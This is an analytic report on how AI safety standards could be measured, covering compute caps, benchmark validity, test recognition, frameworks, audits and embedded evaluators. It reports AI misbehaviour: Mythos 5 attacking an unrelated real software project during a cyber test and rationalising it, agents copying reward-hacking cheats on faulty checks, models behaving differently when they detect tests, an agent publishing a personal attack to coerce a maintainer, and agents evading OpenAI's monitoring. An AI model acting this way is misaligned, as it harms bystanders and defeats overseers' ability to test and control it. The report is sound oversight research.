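Kaplan would combine the measures with Amodei's suggestion that companies wait a set number of days after training a powerful model before using it for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed down on their own. OpenAI's leaders said they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Such pauses slow progress less if researchers spend them improving algorithms.

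Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a way to check. A company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their illustration, capability research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute, and an agreement shifts most of that to serving customers and safety work. This would restrict experiments as well as large training runs without banning any topic. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI research accelerates itself. The estimate is rough. They also admit they have no crisp definition of capability research, so companies would have an obvious reason to label their experiments as something else.

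## Experiments and reviews: what safety tests measure

Several of the quantities Anthropic wants to track would come from tests. Using a test in a standard means drawing a conclusion about danger from its score. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that conclusion.

Suppose a test called "agent safety" consists of 200 written questions about whether various actions are acceptable. The score measures how well a model answers such questions. Claiming that the model is safe to leave in charge of a computer requires further evidence. Psychologists face the same problem when they test for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They check whether the questions cover every important part of the trait (content validity) and whether scores predict later behaviour (predictive validity). They also check that scores agree with other tests of the same trait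 (convergent validity) and don't merely reflect something else, such as general knowledge (discriminant validity).

Negotiators can read a test's questions and judge whether it looks sensible. Predictive validity, or how well scores predict real incidents, matters more for a safety standard but is much harder to establish. Researchers would need years of incident records for models with different scores, and some of the dangers have never occurred. The EU's Code of Practice at least raises the issue. NAAIMES points out that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions.

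### How researchers justify their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their creators had dealt with these questions. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, an AI model cut them to 522, and 29 specialists chose the final 445 by hand.

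For each benchmark, a specialist answered 21 questions about what its creators wanted to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. Reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers twice. Agreement between the two codings was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

Most papers (78 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Benchmarks of alignment, about 8 per cent of the sample, often targeted contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 per cent of all benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27 per cent used questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Such questions can subtly distort results. For example, an exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so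 a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53 per cent presented evidence of construct validity. The benchmarks in the other 47 per cent may still measure the right thing, but a government adopting one of them would have to check that itself.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it has little on the private tests that governments use for weapons or hacking. Those government tests may be better because specialists build them for a particular danger, but outsiders have less chance to find their faults.

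Some of this research has already reached international guidance. The NAAIMES document of July 2026 repeats several recommendations from Bean and colleagues almost word for word, including that evaluators should define precisely what a test measures and list what it leaves out. An evaluator who follows this advice will know the limits of a score but may still have no better test to use.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

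In 2024, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues checked the discriminant validity of safety benchmarks. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They collected the scores of several dozen models on standard capability benchmarks and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weighting that captured most of the variation between models. They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety benchmark. The usual formula for such a rank correlation, when no models tie, is:

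ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. A developer could probably raise its score on that test just by building a more capable model. If they instead rank 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 on the safety test, the squared differences add up to 22 and ρ is −0.1, so the test measures something that doesn't rise with capability.

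Many safety benchmarks did not measure safety separately from general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, rose closely with capability, but scores for social bias and for resisting attempts to bypass safeguards did not. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they contained more of that knowledge.

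Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The widely used Brier score tracked capability closely because it also rewards accuracy, but a measure of calibration error alone did not. Two countries could therefore agree to test calibration and, using different formulas, still disagree about which models had improved.

A benchmark can be useful despite a high correlation, because people benefit when a model repeats fewer myths, whatever the reason. But a standard that accepted such a score as proof of safety work would reward developers for something they were going to do anyway.

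*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extends this approach by checking 56 benchmarks for both convergent and discriminant validity. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately rather than giving a single safety score. Some dangers grow with capability, so a score that improves with capability could hide them.

### Asking a model and watching it act

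The UK AI Security Institute found a danger it was not testing for in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test of hacking skill. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The people it targeted had no connection to its task, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

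*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the most serious run. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator produced realistic responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

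After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still went ahead with the attack in every run. After the investigators added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

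Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task influences the conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Their explanation is tentative because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

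Mythos 5 could have received full marks in the imagined 200-question test for its answers about the harmful action it later took. A standard that relied on written answers would measure whether a model can identify a harmful action, but not whether it refrains from taking it.

To measure how common the behaviour was, the investigators also built 100 simulated security challenges. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it usually gave when it didn't.

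| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
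| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack if that were easier. More capable OpenAI models had higher rates, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. As in July, the models' cyber safeguards were off, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

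### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned alignment testing. The newer models had higher rates on both measures, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

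A model that believes its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would outside the laboratory. This could bias the result in the opposite direction from a model's suspicion that its alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its commands were fake, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. Astra's attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real targets. But in July, Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor reason to dismiss an attack.

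By 2025, researchers were already measuring whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of its automated audit conversations.

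These figures don't form a trend, because the tests and definitions differed. Counting only written suspicions probably understates how often models recognise a test, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Asking the model directly may overstate it by suggesting the idea.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test. More realistic tests can reduce the problem. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* found that models suspected testing less often in a more realistic set-up. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capability, which would make a low score misleading.

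Passing a test can be weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs. If the runs are like real use, its failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, because a model that failed 3 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of 100 clean runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Now suppose the model recognised the test in 80 runs and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 20 runs are informative, and the same reasoning gives a limit of 14 per cent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it recognised the test in all 100 runs, the pass would set no limit on its failure rate. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, such recognition would raise the share of dangerous models that pass.

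### One agent or a team

Most tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly use groups of AI agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads within such groups. Each agent was a separate session of one of six commercial models.

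Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to satisfy a particular check, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty check pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

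The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty team record, with a sentence saying that code passing the visible checks is accepted | 33% |
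| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The sentence about acceptance accounts for part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent. When Vaid included it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. In a separate experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

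Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't establish a general difference between companies, since Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Agents may have read the accepted label as permission, or they may have learned a working method from the record. The label mattered, because the same cheat spread less when Vaid marked it as rejected. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, which suggests that seeing the method also influenced them.

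Vaid then placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Cheating reached 30 per cent after three further rounds where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

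The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The habit largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. The models did not change, and the agents' surroundings therefore seem to explain most of the cheating.

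The tasks made cheating unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Even so, a certificate based on testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would record a cheating rate of 7 per cent, while a company using the same model in teams could see a very different rate. Vaid suggests letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. A standard could adopt this, but it would have to specify the team as well as the model, and there are far more possible teams than models.

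### Running the same test in several laboratories

A shared standard also works only if laboratories in different countries get similar results on the same model. The network now called NAAIMES has tried this in three joint exercises, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

In the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a form of hallucination. The network reported that small differences in method, and techniques for optimising the model, could affect the results. These tests should be among the easiest to reproduce, because the model was open-weight and the questions were fairly conventional.

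The second exercise covered cybersecurity and languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the multilingual part, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of AI judges compared with human reviewers. A model could therefore pass a test in English even if its safeguards work less well for many of its users.

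The third exercise tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, while Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Two models acted as agents in the fraud and leakage tests, two others judged them, and people then annotated the results. The participants mainly wanted to find problems in the testing methods, so they did not intend the results to certify a model.

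Two laboratories can get different results for the same model even if both follow the network's guidance. NAAIMES wants evaluators to score answers in the same way, but lets them decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings. Using a fixed prompt makes models comparable, while tuning the prompt to one model better shows what that model can do. If a standard set a danger threshold at 50 per cent, the two laboratories' results could fall on opposite sides of it, with one reporting 40 per cent from a fixed prompt and the other 65 per cent after a week of tuning. Both results could be right, so the standard would have to state how much effort evaluators should put into getting a model's best performance.

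Scores can also differ by chance. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a large pool of questions correctly, and two laboratories each test it on 100 questions drawn at random. Their scores will differ by 10 points or more about one time in six, even if everything else is identical. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came without an estimate of uncertainty, so a government could easily mistake such a gap for a real disagreement.

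### What a failed test proves

Tests have nevertheless found dangers that argument alone had not established. The joint exercise on agents showed that they could struggle with sensitive information even when no one was trying to trick them. According to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Singapore and South Korea followed up by testing agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. A test designed only around malicious attackers would have missed these leaks.

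Simulations can also prepare people for real events. Since 2025, Anthropic had been looking in simulated workplaces for "agentic misalignment", including attempts to coerce people. Anthropic (2026) describes a later, real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

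The British incident shows that a test can reveal more than its score. UK AISI was measuring hacking skill, and its security team discovered the attacks by noticing unusual data transfers. If the institute had recorded only whether the model retrieved the protected data, it might have reported an impressive result and missed the attacks, which were the most important finding. A standard could require evaluators to monitor and record the whole run.

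A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A single attack shows that a model can attack and will do so under some conditions, but no number of runs without an attack shows what it would do under other conditions. Failures can also mislead if the test is faulty or the model behaves worse because it believes the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use.

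This asymmetry suggests using tests mainly as alarms. A standard based on this approach would delay a model's release after a failure until the developer had explained and corrected the behaviour, and would allow a limited release with continued monitoring after a pass. Other countries could also check a failure more easily than a pass, because a failure leaves a specific record to examine. After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic separately analysed the same transcripts, and UK AISI also arranged for METR to review them.

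## Compliance records: whether reports and audits show lower risk

A failed test makes people safer only if the developer acts on it. Companies set out what they would do in published safety frameworks, and lawmakers increasingly treat these documents as evidence that a company is managing its risks. But a company may not follow its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. Even a company that runs every test it promised and pauses at the threshold it chose will pause too late if that threshold is too high.

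Outsiders can read a company's compliance documents, but they rarely see what the company does, and they can't count catastrophes that didn't happen. Most research is therefore about the documents.

### Scores for safety frameworks

Publishing a framework was one of the Seoul commitments. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. All three Chinese signatories were among the 8 that had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

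Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Mentioning a practice without detail earned 10 per cent, while a detailed commitment earned 75 per cent or more. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

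Some of the lowest scores concern whether companies are looking for the right dangers. Almost none of the companies committed to a process for finding risks not already on their lists, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

These scores measure promises, so a framework earns credit for containing a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The scores also depend on the assessors' choices. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which uses broader evidence such as research and model cards, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. If a regulator set the pass mark at 15 per cent, Meta would pass only on SaferAI's scale. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

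The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices more generally, from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table shows the SaferAI scores beside the grades in FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the 2026 grades reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

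| Company | SaferAI, framework only | FLI, summer 2025 | FLI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D (1.23) | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the best grade for a safety framework was a B−, but no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks. The three leading companies' scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.25 points in a year. These small gains may not reflect better practice, because the institute also changed its questions, for example by raising the number of indicators on information sharing from five to ten. Axios reports that the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to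 pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. A company's overall grade can evidently rise even as it backs away from the commitment most relevant to a catastrophe.

### Reports that nobody checks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run the Hiroshima code's own reporting system since February 2025. It lists 25 reports from the first round and another 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. The participants range from OpenAI to a preparatory school in South Korea.

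No study appears to have scored these reports. Some participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a system for ranking or scoring them, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found most of them high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results, and most did not clearly separate practices already in use from plans. This was partly because many items on the questionnaire asked only whether an organisation did something. Filling it in still helped some companies find gaps and clarify who was responsible for what.

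The OECD publishes the reports without verifying them and warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. A buyer who treats a company's listing as evidence of safety ignores that warning.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring conduct. They divided the eight commitments companies had made to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had acted on them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

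A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, so the result for model weight security is hard to interpret. High scores are ambiguous too, because a company may already have been doing what it promised.

When companies choose which risks to report, they tend to choose familiar ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, competitive racing or the concentration of power, which the experts considered among the most severe risks. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. The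 sample excludes several leading developers that were not publicly listed at the time, and a company may work on a risk without mentioning it. Still, a rule that only required companies to report "their AI risks" would probably lead them to write much more about discrimination than about loss of control.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Organisations can obtain accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which the main international standards bodies published in December 2023 and which sets requirements for an AI management system. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that such standards govern how an organisation runs its processes to achieve its quality objectives, with risk management as only one component.

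To get the certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor examines the records and interviews staff to confirm that the company has these processes in place and follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter visits in between.

The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful behaviour, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might refuse to release a model that gives any useful help with toxins while another might release one that gives a good deal of help, and both could hold the same certificate.

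Anthropic announced in January 2025 that auditors had certified how it manages AI. Eighteen months later, its Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The attack doesn't suggest that the auditors made a mistake, because they hadn't certified how any model behaves. But a government that had accepted the certificate as proof of a safe model would have been misled.

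The certificate still has some value, because a company that can't establish who is responsible for a model is unlikely to respond well when the model fails a test. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies' own frameworks tend to leave the reasons for their thresholds implicit, whereas the international risk management standards call for a justification. Some company frameworks, however, provide for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly address.

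### Industries that can count the harm

Nobody has measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 or a published framework reduces harm from AI. In other industries, researchers have compared companies' procedures with their pollution levels or injury counts.

A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association later started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice, including ones on preventing pollution and running plants safely. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using federal records of toxic releases from roughly 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

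Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Pollution was falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully report progress every year while doing no better than non-members. King and Lenox blamed the lack of explicit sanctions against members who ignored the codes.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme, but in a separate study they found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary AI standard might do more to prevent model theft, which developers already fear, than harms that fall mainly on others.

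The evidence for government inspections is better. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which are harder for an employer to alter for an inspector than its own safety log. The improvement lasted for years, unlike the brief ones at the nursing homes that Chen and Dillender studied.

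A reporting rule can work without site visits. Britain has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that these companies then cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers.

| Scheme | How companies came under it | What the scheme required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | They chose to belong to the trade association | Following the industry's codes | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members |
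| California inspections | The agency drew them at random | Fixing hazards found by an inspector who could impose fines | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| British emissions reporting | The law covered all listed companies | Publishing the amount of emissions | Emissions about 8% lower than at European peers |

The research methods may explain part of the contrast between the first two schemes. The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than average, and they may have differed from the rest in ways King and Lenox could not measure. A lottery avoids that problem. Differences between the schemes probably mattered too. The Californian inspectors came from outside, looked at physical hazards such as an unguarded machine, and could punish an employer that did nothing.

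The British result suggests that what companies have to disclose also matters. Figures for carbon dioxide emissions measure the harm, or something very close to it. Hiroshima reports mostly describe procedures, so an investor reading two of them would struggle to tell which company causes less harm.

### How procedure and practice drift apart

Sociologists had predicted that formal rules might leave the underlying work unchanged. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal procedures because regulators, customers and the public expect them. Applying the procedures strictly might disrupt the work, so managers keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. One of their main examples was schools, which keep careful track of teachers' qualifications and pupils' attendance but seldom inspect what happens in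 the classroom.

A company's formal safety procedures can be decoupled from its actual decisions without anyone lying. For example, an AI company might have a safety committee whose qualified members approve every release and keep complete minutes. But if the company announces the launch date first and the committee receives the test results the evening before, the committee will probably have little effect.

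Michael Power called audits rituals of verification in *The Audit Society* (1997) because they can reassure everyone involved whether or not the work has improved. When auditors can't judge the work directly, they check the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation responds by producing records that are easy to check. When a scandal reveals that an audit missed something, people usually demand more audits.

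Power also described the opposite failure, which he called colonisation, where the audit changes the work too much. Staff begin to value what auditors record and neglect the rest, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Closer inspection helps against decoupling, but it could make colonisation worse unless inspectors look beyond a fixed list of items.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to check whether an AI company follows its own framework. A reviewer could grade the company's promises as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation, or convert them into controls, which are specific steps the reviewer can verify. For example, a promise of "strong security" might become a rule that only 20 named employees can copy a model, with a log of every copy. That rule is easier to follow and to check, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the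 log whether a thief could get in another way.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, several leading companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, which could show what the companies do as well as what they report. Until then, outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these evaluators often had limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught problems like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

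*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

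This is a serious limitation for an international agreement. A customer may reasonably assume that a well-known supplier isn't deceiving its auditor. A government worried about a rival's secret programme can't make that assumption, and even the most thorough audit now possible would do little to resolve its worry.

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out conditions for credible work of this kind. It asks companies to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, and to use several organisations that can report their disagreements. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should be free to publish their methods and results, with only temporary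 redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. If they reach unwelcome conclusions, they should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding.

Anthropic was the first to do something like this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, which seems hard to reconcile with the forum's condition on other business.

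The redactions removed most of the key evidence behind METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check it. That is more uncomfortable because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

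OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Apollo has six people for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

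There is already some evidence that evaluators can change AI companies' practices. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. Nobody has yet measured whether incidents fell as a result.

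### Who employs the evaluators

Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much AI safety research. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, which fund evaluators, while staff move among all three. The paper asks how people would react if charities connected to oil companies funded those companies' inspectors.

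*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. Its checklist has a question about whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the evaluation, but none about whether the evaluator left recently or is discussing a job there. One person on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "no". The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them, but it doesn't bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors.

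METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

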